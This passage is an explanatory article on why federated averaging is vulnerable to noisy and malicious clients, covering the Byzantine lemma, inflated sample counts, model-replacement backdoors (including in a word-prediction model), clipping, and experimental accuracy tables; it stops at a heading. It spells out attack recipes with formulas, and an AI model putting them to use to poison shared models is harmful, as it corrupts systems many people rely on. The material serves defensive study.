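# Why federated averaging is vulnerable to noisy or malicious clients, and how domain-aware aggregation tries to limit the damage

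## How federated averaging works and how clients differ

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into one global model. This is useful when the data are private, such as photos, typed messages or medical scans, or too bulky to upload.

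In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its combining method, federated averaging (FedAvg). Their motivating examples were photo ranking and next-word prediction on phones. Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026) still describe FedAvg as the standard in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*.

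### One round of federated averaging

The model is a neural network. What passes between clients and server is its parameters, a long list of numbers that fixes the network's answer to any input. Training means adjusting those numbers, and FedAvg does it in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client splits its own data into small batches. For each batch it works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error, and makes that change. It may go through its data several times.
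3. Each client sends back its trained model. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned models, and the average becomes the global model for the next round.

The average in the last step gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Here $w$ is the new global model, $k$ runs over the clients in the round, $w_k$ is the model client $k$ sent back, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $N$ is the sum of the $n_k$. The fraction $n_k/N$ is the client's aggregation weight. Suppose three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a parameter has the value 0.2 in the first client's model, 0.3 in the second's and 0.5 in the third's, its new global value is 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.26. The server calculates this weighted average separately for every parameter.

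An equivalent way to write the step is often more convenient. Call the old global model $w_{\text{old}}$, and call the difference $w_k - w_{\text{old}}$ the client's update. Because the weights add up to one, the new global model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates:

$$w = w_{\text{old}} + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\,(w_k - w_{\text{old}})$$

Averaging two networks does not necessarily produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all clients start each round from the same model. FedAvg also greatly reduced communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour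 photographs in ten classes, it reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training, with one exchange per batch, needed 99,000.

The server has no access to the clients' data, so it has to rely on each client to report $n_k$ truthfully. The formula also includes no check on $w_k$, so a single client can in principle steer the whole average. McMahan and colleagues knew that real clients sometimes send corrupted updates, but left the problem outside the scope of their paper.

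### Layers

A neural network consists of layers of parameters, and each layer processes the output of the one before. One of the digit networks in the 2016 experiments had about 1.66 million parameters in four layers: two that slide small filters across the image, one that combines the filters' results, and one that outputs a score for each digit.

Roughly speaking, the early layers of an image network come to respond to simple local patterns such as edges, strokes and patches of colour, and the late layers to the combinations of patterns that separate one class from another. The change is gradual, but many researchers split the network at a single point for convenience. *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides it into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and a classifier,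 which turns those numbers into class scores.

FedAvg does not use this structure. A client with an aggregation weight of 0.3 has that weight in every layer, whether or not its data are useful for training that layer.

### Label skew and domain skew

If every client held a random sample from one common pool, the returned models would differ only by chance. Real clients are not like that. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, sorts the differences by means of the probability distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ on each client. Label skew means that the mix of labels $P(y)$ varies from client to client, while the inputs that go with a given label, $P(x \mid y)$, look the same everywhere. Domain skew is the reverse. The mix of labels is the same, but the inputs that go with a label look different:

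$$P_i(x \mid y) \neq P_j(x \mid y), \qquad P_i(y) = P_j(y)$$

for two clients $i$ and $j$.

To produce label skew, McMahan and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, sorted it by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients. Most clients had only two digits. A client might have only 3s and 7s, but its 3s looked similar to other clients' 3s.

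By contrast, *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave each of its five clients all ten digits in the same proportions but drew each client's images from a different collection, or domain. One client had MNIST, and another had SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. A 3 in MNIST is a bare pen stroke on a plain background, whereas a 3 in SVHN may be a metal numeral on a painted wall with half of the next digit in the frame. The experiment limited each client to 7,438 training images so that differences in size could not account for the results. The paper's real-world example is medical imaging, where several hospitals may treat much the same cancers but use scanners that produce images with different intensity and contrast.

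Both kinds of skew hurt FedAvg, though in these experiments they hurt it differently. With the two-digit clients, one configuration needed 229 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 20 rounds when the same data were shuffled. It was slow, but it got there. Wang and colleagues ran FedAvg on 20 clients spread over four digit collections and measured accuracy on each collection separately:

| Collection | Clients | FedAvg accuracy |
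|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten) | 3 | 96.0% |
| USPS (handwritten, postal) | 6 | 89.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 88.0% |
| SYN (computer-generated) | 5 | 51.1% |

The 45-point gap between the best and worst domains arose among honest clients. The number of clients per domain does not explain it, since MNIST had the fewest and did best. The experiments show that a model can look acceptable on average (81.2% here) and still be close to useless for one group of clients. They do not prove that domain skew is the worse problem in general, because they used different networks and amounts of data.

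Some clients get a less accurate model from FedAvg than from training alone. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, six clients each held images in one style, such as clip art, paintings or quick line drawings. The client with line drawings reached 73.1% accuracy when it trained alone and 56.1% with FedAvg. The clip-art client's accuracy rose from 41.0% alone to 48.8% with FedAvg.

Real data probably have both skews. Clients also hold very different amounts of data, and since federated averaging weights each client by $n_k/N$, a domain with a lot of data pulls the average towards itself.

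These differences matter for security because an honest client from a rare domain can send an update unlike the others. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a server that discards unusual updates may discard this client's update along with the bad ones.

### Noisy, malicious and Byzantine clients

A noisy client follows the rules but sends a poor model. Software may have stretched the pictures from its low-resolution camera, its user may have mislabelled an example by tapping the wrong button, or a bug in the code that prepares the data may have inverted every pixel. In a data centre, an engineer could find the bug by inspecting the data, but in federated learning nobody at the server can see the clients' data. The 2019 survey describes honest failures as generally less damaging than attacks, but potentially more common.

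A malicious client chooses its data or its update to harm or steer the global model. It can poison its data, for example by swapping labels, and then train as the server asked. Or it can skip training and send parameters of its own choosing, which gives it much finer control. Poisoned data reach the server only as an altered update, so a defence that worked against arbitrary updates would also work against poisoned data.

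In distributed computing, "Byzantine" describes a faulty machine that may output anything. A Byzantine client is the worst case that a proof assumes. It may know the honest clients' updates, coordinate with other bad clients, and give its own update a normal size and spread. Noisy clients are a mild special case. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) uses "Byzantine attack" only for attempts to spoil the model's overall performance and treats backdoors as a separate category. The wider meaning seems better, since backdoors are among the things a client could send if it can send anything.

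One bad client matters more when there are fewer clients. A single phone among millions may be insignificant, but one of ten institutions could have an enormous effect. Institutions also tend to take part in every round, which gives an attacker at one of them many attempts. Most experiments on domain skew resemble the institutional case. Li and colleagues used five clients for their main digit test, and Wang and colleagues used 10 or 20.

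### Lowering accuracy and planting a backdoor

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the global model less accurate overall. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tries to make the model give a chosen answer when a certain trigger appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. The survey's example is an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The model learns to associate the mark with birds, so the attacker can later add the mark to a picture of a green car to make the model classify it as a bird. Some backdoors need no added mark. For example, the attacker can train the model to classify all green cars as birds, so that the trigger is a colour some cars already have.

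*CARVY-FL* (2026) points out that an untargeted attack lowers accuracy on ordinary data, which gives the operator a chance to notice it and retrain, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes an attacker who wants the model to give a chosen label to inputs with the trigger while performing well enough on other inputs to pass basic checks. An attack could also fall between these two aims, for example by ruining the model for one hospital's scans but not for anyone else's.

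Experimenters therefore need two measures. Clean accuracy is the percentage of test inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the percentage of inputs with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Inputs that already belong to the chosen class should not count, since a correct label would look like a successful attack. A good defence keeps clean accuracy high and attack success rate low.

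Clean accuracy and attack success rate can each mislead without the other. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 in which 20% of the clients were malicious. Under two backdoor attacks, four robust aggregation rules, which replace the average and are meant to limit the influence of outliers, kept clean accuracy high, but the attacks still succeeded more than 89% of the time. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed these failures. The paper's proposed method reached about 83% clean accuracy with attack success rates of 2.5% and 1.9%, though these figures deserve some caution because they come from the method's own designers.

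When clients come from several domains, clean accuracy should also be broken down by domain, because a defence could score well on average even if it excluded the one client with unusual data.

### What "domain-aware" usually means

Most researchers who use the phrase "domain-aware aggregation" are not trying to defend against attackers. *Cross-Domain Federated Semantic Communication with Global Representation Alignment and Domain-Aware Aggregation* (2025) uses it for a rule that stops clients from a data-rich domain from dominating the global model. Wang and colleagues use it for a method that considers domains as well as data size when setting aggregation weights, and their main tests contain no malicious clients. *FedDAP* (2026) calls its design domain-aware because it keeps separate summaries of each class for each domain, and evaluates it by average accuracy on three image collections.

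Other related methods for handling domain skew go by different names. *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser* (2025) combines some parts of the network across all clients and other parts mainly among similar clients. *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (2026) groups clients into clusters, trains a specialist model in each, and joins the specialists' feature extractors.

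Only some of the methods that look at domains or layers are designed for security. *FedSurrogate*, which starts from the layers that matter most, is one of them. But a rule designed for fairness between domains also changes how much a bad client's model counts, for better or worse. It therefore makes sense to judge both kinds of method by how much of a bad model reaches the global model and by what happens to an honest client whose domain few others share.

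## Why one client can move the average

Federated averaging is a weighted sum, so a change in one client's update shifts the global model in proportion to that client's weight. If $a_k$ is the aggregation weight of client $k$ and $u_k$ is its update, the server adds $\sum_k a_k u_k$ to the old global model. If client $k$ sends $u_k + d$ instead and the other updates stay the same, the new global model shifts by $a_k d$. This shift does not depend on the other clients' updates, so they cannot reduce it, and $d$ can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier three-client example, if the client with a weight of 0.1 had sent 100.5 instead of 0.5, the average would have been 10.26 instead of 0.26.

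A client with a small weight can still move the average, but it has to send a bigger number. To move the model by 5, a client with a weight of 0.1 has to deviate by 50, and one with a weight of 0.001 has to deviate by 5,000.

Suppose ten clients have equal weights and the model has a single parameter. Nine clients send 1 and the tenth sends 101. The mean is (9 + 101)/10 = 11, while the median, the middle value after sorting, is 1. If the tenth client sends 1,001 instead, the mean rises to 101 but the median is still 1. The survey *Federated Learning* (2021) explains that if more than half of the values lie in some range, the median must lie in that range too.

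The tenth client could also be an honest client from a rare domain, in which case a median of 1 would serve it badly. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk et al., 2025) illustrates the same situation with six clients. When one input lies far from the other five, the server cannot tell whether it came from an honest client with very different data or from a Byzantine client.

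### No choice of weights helps

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the problem affects every weighted sum, not just the one in FedAvg. In their setting, each machine sends the result of a single training step, but the algebra is the same for federated updates. If the server calculates $\sum_k a_k u_k$ and none of the weights $a_k$ is zero, a single Byzantine client can make the total equal any target $T$.

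The proof consists of solving one equation. Call the Byzantine client number $K$. It sends

$$u_K = \frac{1}{a_K}\left(T - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} a_k u_k\right)$$

The server multiplies this by $a_K$ and adds the other clients' weighted updates. Those updates cancel against the sum in the brackets, leaving $T$.

In the ten-client example, the formula becomes $10T - 9$. A client that wants a mean of 11 sends 101, and one that wants a mean of 0 sends −9. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of the second kind, in which one client sends the opposite of everyone else's combined update and so cancels it. The target can also differ from the honest result in just one layer of the network.

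The lemma applies to any weights the server chooses before it looks at the updates. A server could give more weight to clients from rare domains, or less to clients with little data, and the attacker would only have to divide by a different $a_K$. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first have to find out which client is Byzantine. If the server instead calculates the weights from the updates, the result is no longer a linear combination and the lemma does not apply. Such a rule may still be easy to attack, but showing this takes a separate argument.

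In statistics, an estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can move its estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of $K$ inputs it is $1/K$, or 10% for ten clients and 0.1% for a thousand, as Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) note in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*. The median's breakdown point is about one half.

The breakdown point is a worst-case measure, and most noisy clients are far from the worst case. A phone with blurred photos does not multiply its update to make up for its small weight. If its deviation is 100, it moves the mean by 10 among ten clients but only by 0.1 among a thousand, so extra honest clients do dilute ordinary noise. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) warns that one faulty client can compromise the shared model just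 as a malicious one can. This seems most likely when a bug produces an enormous number or a value that is "not a number", which is how computers mark the result of an impossible calculation such as zero divided by zero. Unless the server checks for such values, a single one in one update makes the average for that parameter "not a number" as well.

### What the attacker needs to know, and how much it must send

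The proof assumes that the client knows the other updates and can send an update of any size. A real client may not meet these conditions.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the other clients' updates, as is usual for a worst-case proof. A client in federated learning normally sees only the global model, but Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* that this can be enough for a good estimate. A client that takes part in two consecutive rounds sees the global model before and after the first of them. The difference is the weighted sum of everyone's updates, and the client can subtract its own share to get the sum of the others'. When the model is close to convergence and further training hardly changes it, this sum is similar from one round to the next, so the client can use it to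 estimate the next one. The estimate is probably better among ten hospitals that take part every time than among phones, where the server picks different clients for each round.

A poor estimate does not do much to protect the model. Let $S$ be the true weighted sum of the other clients' updates and $\hat{S}$ the attacker's estimate of it. The attacker sends $(T - \hat{S})/a_K$, and the total comes to

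$$T + (S - \hat{S})$$

The total misses the target by exactly the error in the estimate. An attacker that knows nothing about the other clients can use $\hat{S} = 0$ and miss only by $S$, the ordinary progress that the honest clients make in one round. This attack is less precise, but it can still push the model as far as the attacker likes.

A limit on size is a much more serious obstacle. Li, Ngai and Voigt give a formula for an attack that makes this easy to see. Out of $K$ clients with equal weights, $M$ are malicious, and each of them sends the average honest update multiplied by $-\epsilon$. If $\bar{u}$ is the average honest update, the mean of all the updates is

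$$\frac{K - M(1+\epsilon)}{K}\,\bar{u}$$

With one malicious client out of ten, the averaged update is $(9 - \epsilon)/10$ times the honest average. If the attacker sends an update opposite to the honest average and equal in length ($\epsilon = 1$), 80% of the progress remains. Training stops at $\epsilon = 9$, and above that the model gets worse every round. At $\epsilon = 100$, one of the two values tested, the model moves backwards at about nine times its normal speed.

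Malicious clients limited to $\epsilon = 1$ need more than half of the places to reverse the direction of the average. In practice, they can use a somewhat larger $\epsilon$ without sending an unusually long update, because honest updates point in different directions and partly cancel, which makes their average shorter than a typical single update.

### Misreported sample counts

In FedAvg, an attacker can also raise its own weight by overstating its number of training examples. Suppose nine clients each report 100 examples, and a tenth, which also has 100, claims to have 9,100. The total is now 10,000, so the tenth client gets 91% of the weight instead of 10%, and each honest client's share drops from 10% to 1%.

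An attacker with 91% of the weight can shift the average a lot without sending an unusual update. If the nine honest clients send 1 and the tenth sends 3, the average is 1.2 with truthful counts and 2.82 with the false count. A limit on the size of updates would not detect this, because 3 might be a normal value. As *Federated Learning* points out, a false count corrupts both the client's own contribution and how the server processes the contributions it receives.

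False counts can also defeat a weighted median, which is the value with half of the total weight on each side. When the nine clients that send 1 hold 9% of the weight and the client that sends 101 holds 91%, the weighted median is 101.

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tests this on handwritten digits and text from Shakespeare. In one test, a single attacker claimed to have 10 million examples. The digit dataset has only 60,000 training images, so this client had more than 99% of the weight. In one attack, it returned the global model with the sign of every parameter reversed. Accuracy fell quickly with the ordinary average, the weighted median and a weighted trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging.

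The server could ignore the counts and give every client the same weight. Cambus and colleagues do this in their analysis to restrict the power of Byzantine clients. But equal weights can reduce accuracy when honest clients hold very different amounts of data. Portnoy and colleagues found this in the Shakespeare test even without an attacker, especially with the median.

Their own solution is to have the server set a ceiling $U$ and treat any larger count as $U$. The server chooses the fraction of clients that might be malicious and the maximum share of the total weight they may hold, then uses the largest $U$ that keeps them within that share. In the example with ten clients, suppose one may be malicious and may hold at most half of the weight. The ceiling is then 900, because 900/(900 + 900) is one half. The false claim of 9,100 now gets 50% of the weight instead of 91%, which is still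 five times what the client should have. In their experiments, this ceiling combined with a median or trimmed mean withstood the attacks, even when 10% of the clients were malicious. The ceiling does not fix the plain average, since a client with any weight above zero can still send an enormous update.

Someone might notice a client that claims 9,100 examples when the others claim 100, so Shi and colleagues consider a less conspicuous lie more practical, in which a client with very little data claims to have a normal amount. In their test, honest clients had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but all 20 clients reported the same number, so the server could not tell from the reported numbers which clients were lying. With four attackers, each should have received about 0.25% of the weight based on its real data, but it received 5%. The attackers otherwise trained as the server asked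 and sent back the poor models one would expect from 100 images. The global model still lost accuracy under several robust aggregation rules.

### Replacing the global model

To plant a backdoor, a malicious client has to bring the global model close to a backdoored model it has trained. If the client submits that model unchanged, averaging dilutes its effect. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that the client can undo this dilution by enlarging its update before sending it, an attack called model replacement.

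Let $X$ be the model that the attacker wants to install. The attacker sends the update $(X - w_{\text{old}})/a_K$, and the server's multiplication by $a_K$ brings it back to its original size. The new global model is

$$w = X + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} a_k u_k$$

which is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' progress in that round. This is the attack from the lemma with the simplest possible estimate of the other updates, namely zero. If ten clients have equal weights and the backdoor requires a parameter to rise by 0.2, the attacker sends a rise of 2. The enlargement does not have to be exact, since half the factor moves the global model half of the way to $X$.

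In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, each client's update counted for about one hundredth of the step, so the attacker multiplied its own by 100. One attacker could then install the backdoor in one round, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same. Attackers that poisoned their data without enlarging the update failed to install the backdoor in a single round.

The attack is more effective late in training. At the beginning, clients are learning the same patterns, so their updates are large and point in similar directions. If nine honest clients out of ten each raise a parameter by 0.5, they move it 0.45 above the value the attacker intended, and probably overwrite the backdoor within a few rounds. Later, the updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and tend to cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted a backdoor into a word-prediction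 model at different points in a 10,000-round run. The model soon lost the backdoor if it was inserted in the very early rounds, but after the first 1,000 rounds it tended to last.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the honest updates did not cancel in its experiments, so the enlargement factor needed adjusting by hand. Part of the explanation may be that convergence only guarantees cancellation across all clients. If every client takes part and the global model has stopped changing, the weighted updates must add up to zero, even if domain skew leaves each client pulling hard towards its own domain. But if the server picks a few clients at random, their updates may all point the same way, and their sum need not be small.

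Other results suggest that enlarging the malicious update does not always help the attacker much. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found that factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and made the model less accurate. This may be because enlargement magnifies every flaw in the attacker's model along with the backdoor.

Opinions also differ on whether the attack is practical. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it less realistic in working systems than a gradual attack. An update a hundred times the normal size is easy to spot if the server can see it. But many systems are designed to use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This protects the clients' privacy, but it also hides how large each update is and which client sent it.

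### A cap on size and pressure over many rounds

The direct defense against enlarged updates is to cap the length of each update, which is usually called clipping. If an update is longer than a limit $C$, the server or the client's software shrinks it to length $C$. A client with weight $a$ can then move the shared model by at most $aC$ per round. With a weight of 0.1 and a cap of 1, the client can move it by at most 0.1, so an attacker can no longer reach a model at a distance of 5 in one round.

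An attacker can still get past the cap by returning in later rounds. Fifty rounds at 0.1 add up to 5 if no other updates push back, and five malicious clients with the same weight could cover that distance in ten rounds. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time, but noted that an attacker with access to several rounds might find better strategies under such a cap. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping combined with random noise, with 1,000 clients per round. Their attack still worked in a single round if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the clients, and settings strict enough to stop it also made the global model much less accurate. With clipping, then, an attacker needs many clients or many rounds instead of one of each. This helps a system with millions of phones more than it helps ten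 institutions that take part in every round.

### What the next round starts from

All clients start each round from the current global model, so damage from one round carries over to the next. If the damage makes the model worse on honest clients' data, their training partly repairs it. How much remains depends on how strongly their updates counteract it.

A simplified model shows the balance. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the global model and where it would have been without the attack, after round $t$. Assume that the honest clients remove a fixed fraction $r$ of this distance in every round, and that the attacker adds $b$:

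$$e_{t+1} = (1 - r)\,e_t + b$$

After a single attack, the push $b$ is zero and the distance shrinks. If it starts at 10 and the honest clients remove 20% per round, about 1.1 is left after ten rounds. If the attacker keeps pushing by the same amount, the distance settles at $b/r$, where the honest clients remove as much each round as the attacker adds. With a push of 0.1, it settles at 0.5 if the honest clients remove 20% per round, but at 10 if they remove 1%. Real networks behave less regularly, and a large enough push could move the model to a point from which further training does not recover it.

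Honest clients' training corrects damage to the model more strongly when the damage increases the error on their data. General damage does this, so Blanco-Justicia and colleagues expect it to last only a few rounds, perhaps just one. A backdoor hardly affects the error on honest data, so the training isn't directed at removing it. It disappears only if the parameters it depends on happen to change while the clients learn other things, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

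The backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested fit this explanation. A backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars, and they suspect this is because green cars were closer to the honest clients' data. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters belonged to individual words, and a client changed only those for words that occurred in its text. Honest clients' updates therefore mostly left a backdoor with a rare trigger sentence intact. Even a fairly weak backdoor triggered by a common phrase remained effective for more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

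Domain skew should have a similar effect. If an attack damages the model only on images from one scanner, only the hospitals with that scanner have data that reveal the damage. If just one hospital has it and that hospital's aggregation weight is 0.05, the other hospitals contribute little or nothing to repairing the model.

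## How much damage noisy and malicious clients do in experiments

A client that makes up its own update can move the average by any amount. A noisy client still runs the training the server asked for, which usually limits how far its update can move the average.

### Wrong labels, damaged inputs and faults

The limit is easiest to see in softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. It has one list of parameters per class and turns an input $x$ into a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$. When it trains on $x$ with the label $y$, the parameters of class $k$ change by

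$$\eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y=k]-p_k\big)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbf{1}[y=k]$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, use this formula to prove that wrong labels can do only a limited amount of harm per step. Whatever the label, the factor in front of $x$ lies between −1 and 1.

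Suppose the model gives a picture of a 3 a probability of 0.91 for class 3 and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. With the correct label, the factor is 0.09 for class 3 and −0.01 for the others, so the parameters change little. If the label is 6, the factor is −0.91 for class 3 and 0.99 for class 6. The wrong label changes the parameters more than ten times as much as the right one, because the model already gives class 3 a high probability. A few wrong labels can therefore dominate a client's update late in training, even though each has a bounded effect.

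Damaged inputs affect the update through $x$ in the formula. If a bug inverts every pixel, a client with pictures of 3s trains its model to associate class 3 with the pixels around the pen stroke instead of those under it. The resulting update is wrong, but not necessarily much longer than a correct one. A scaling bug can be far worse. Programmers usually divide pixel values by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. If one client's software skips this step, its inputs are 255 times as large, and its first training step can be 255 times as long, even if every label is correct.

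Noisy clients do more damage to the global model when they make the same mistake. Suppose $M$ of $K$ equally weighted clients are noisy and each one's update contains an error of length $s$. The error in the average has length $sM/K$ if the clients' errors are identical, but typically $s\sqrt{M}/K$ if they point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel. With 20 noisy clients out of 100 and $s=1$, that is 0.2 for identical errors and about 0.045 for unrelated ones.

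Random wrong labels are somewhere in between. If clients label the picture of a 3 with a class drawn at random from all ten, the average factor is 0.1 − 0.91 = −0.81 for class 3 and 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 for each other class. The pushes towards particular wrong classes even out, but the clients still make the model less sure of the 3. If a shared bug in their labelling software turns every 3 into a 6, the pushes are all towards class 6 and don't even out.

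If all clients hold the same mix of classes and 40% of them have bad labels, training with random labels would settle at a probability of about 0.64 for class 3 and 0.04 for every other class, given an image of a 3. With the common bug, it would settle at 0.6 for class 3 and 0.4 for class 6. The model still gives the right answer in both cases, but with the common bug the margin is small, and it disappears if the clients with bad labels happen to hold most of the 3s.

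### A test with 200 clients

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, measured these effects on a larger scale. They compared federated averaging with ten established robust rules and their own method, FedLAW, using a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST and a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Each client made three passes over its data per round, and training lasted 200 rounds on MNIST and 400 on CIFAR-10.

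The clients differ by label skew, not by domain. They are split into ten groups of 20, one group for each class. An image goes to the group of its own class with probability $q$ and otherwise to one of the other nine groups at random. At $q=0.9$, about 90% of the images in the "3" group are 3s. The experiments also include a less skewed setting, $q=0.6$.

Parsa and colleagues fill one group with malicious clients before starting on the next, so 20 malicious clients make up the whole group for one class, and 80 make up the groups for four classes. They chose this placement because it is hard to defend against, and they report that federated averaging loses much more accuracy with it than with randomly placed attackers. Their results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

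The tables cover five attacks:

- **Label flipping:** each malicious client changes every label $l$ to $9-l$, so that 3s become 6s, and then trains normally.
- **Backdoor:** each malicious client puts a black square of 8 × 8 pixels in the middle of its images, gives them random labels, and then trains normally.
- **Inverse gradient:** each malicious client works out the change that would reduce its error and sends the opposite.
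- **Double attack:** half of the malicious clients use the inverse gradient attack in the second round, and the other half add random noise to the model's parameters in the fifth.
- **"A little is enough" (LIE):** the malicious clients calculate the mean and standard deviation of the updates for every parameter, and all send the mean plus a small multiple of the standard deviation.

Plain averaging reached the following accuracies at $q=0.9$, averaged over five runs:

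| Data set | Attack | 10% malicious | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Label flipping | 88.1% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 56.1% |
| MNIST | Backdoor | 88.4% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 79.7% |
| MNIST | Inverse gradient | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Double attack | 89.4% | 86.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| MNIST | LIE | 90.1% | 88.5% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 61.7% | 54.9% | 48.6% | 41.2% |
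| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 66.4% | 63.2% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inverse gradient | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Double attack | 62.1% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 39.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIE | 66.5% | 64.3% | 51.7% | 33.0% |

The table has no row without an attack, so the best results at 10%, about 90% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10, give a rough idea of what the average would reach if every client were honest.

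In the label flipping and backdoor rows, the "malicious" clients follow the training procedure exactly. An honest client with the same bad data would send the same update, so these rows also measure the harm from noisy clients, although few real clients have every label wrong. When 40% of clients had such data, the shared labelling error lowered accuracy by about 34 points on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10, while random labels lowered it by about 10 and 11 points. One would expect this pattern if random errors partly cancel and shared errors add up.

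The comparison might understate the damage that random labels would do on ordinary pictures, because all the randomly labelled images contain a black square. The network can learn to treat pictures with a square differently and leave its answers for ordinary pictures mostly unchanged.

The placement of the malicious clients also explains why label flipping hurts so much when 40% of clients are malicious. The four malicious groups together hold about 93% of the images from their four classes, so nearly all the training labels for those classes are wrong. A model that misclassified all four classes could reach at most 60% accuracy, and the measured accuracy on MNIST was 56.1%. With 10% malicious clients, federated averaging did better than this reasoning would suggest. Accuracy was only about two points below the best result in the table, even though 90% of the labels for one class were wrong.

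Label skew also affects how much damage malicious clients do. At $q=0.6$, honest clients hold more of every class, and averaging still reached 92.2% accuracy on MNIST when 20% of clients flipped labels and 77.7% when 40% did.

### Why reversed updates are so much worse

All five runs of the inverse gradient attack at $q=0.9$ ended at exactly 10.00% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes and suggests that training broke down completely. The accuracy fell this low even though the attackers did not enlarge their updates.

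This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which one client out of ten sent the opposite of the average honest update and 80% of the progress remained. The attacker there opposed the whole honest update, whereas the attackers here oppose it on a single class that almost no other clients have examples of.

When an honest client trains on 3s, $p_3$ rises towards 1, so the factor $1-p_3$ in the softmax formula shrinks and the client's changes die out. A client that reverses its changes drives $p_3$ towards 0, so the factor grows to nearly 1 in size and the client's changes stay near full strength however wrong the model becomes. The honest clients with 3s push back, but they hold only a tenth of the 3s. In a network with several layers, larger parameters tend to produce larger changes, so the process probably speeds up until the numbers are useless.

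Label flipping has no such runaway effect. Once the model classifies 3s as 6s, the factor for clients with flipped labels is close to zero, so their updates barely change the model. The model misclassifies the 3s, but its parameters remain in a normal range and it can still classify the other digits correctly.

With the milder skew ($q=0.6$), federated averaging under the inverse gradient attack had an accuracy on MNIST of 84.2% with 10% malicious clients and 74.1% with 20%, before collapsing to 10% with 30%. The first two losses, about 8 and 19 points, are roughly what a model would lose if it failed on one digit and then on two. On CIFAR-10, accuracy collapsed with 20% malicious clients.

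LIE works in almost the opposite way. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for some parameter, $\delta$ is the fraction of malicious clients and $z$ is the multiple they use, the average becomes

$$(1-\delta)\,\mu+\delta\,(\mu+z\sigma)=\mu+\delta z\sigma$$

With 40% malicious clients and $z=1$, for example, the average moves by 0.4 standard deviations. This lowered accuracy on MNIST by about 6 points. The damage was greater on CIFAR-10, where the average's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 33.0% as the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 40%. A small push in the same direction every round can apparently add up to a large drop in accuracy on a harder task.

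### How the robust rules did in the same test

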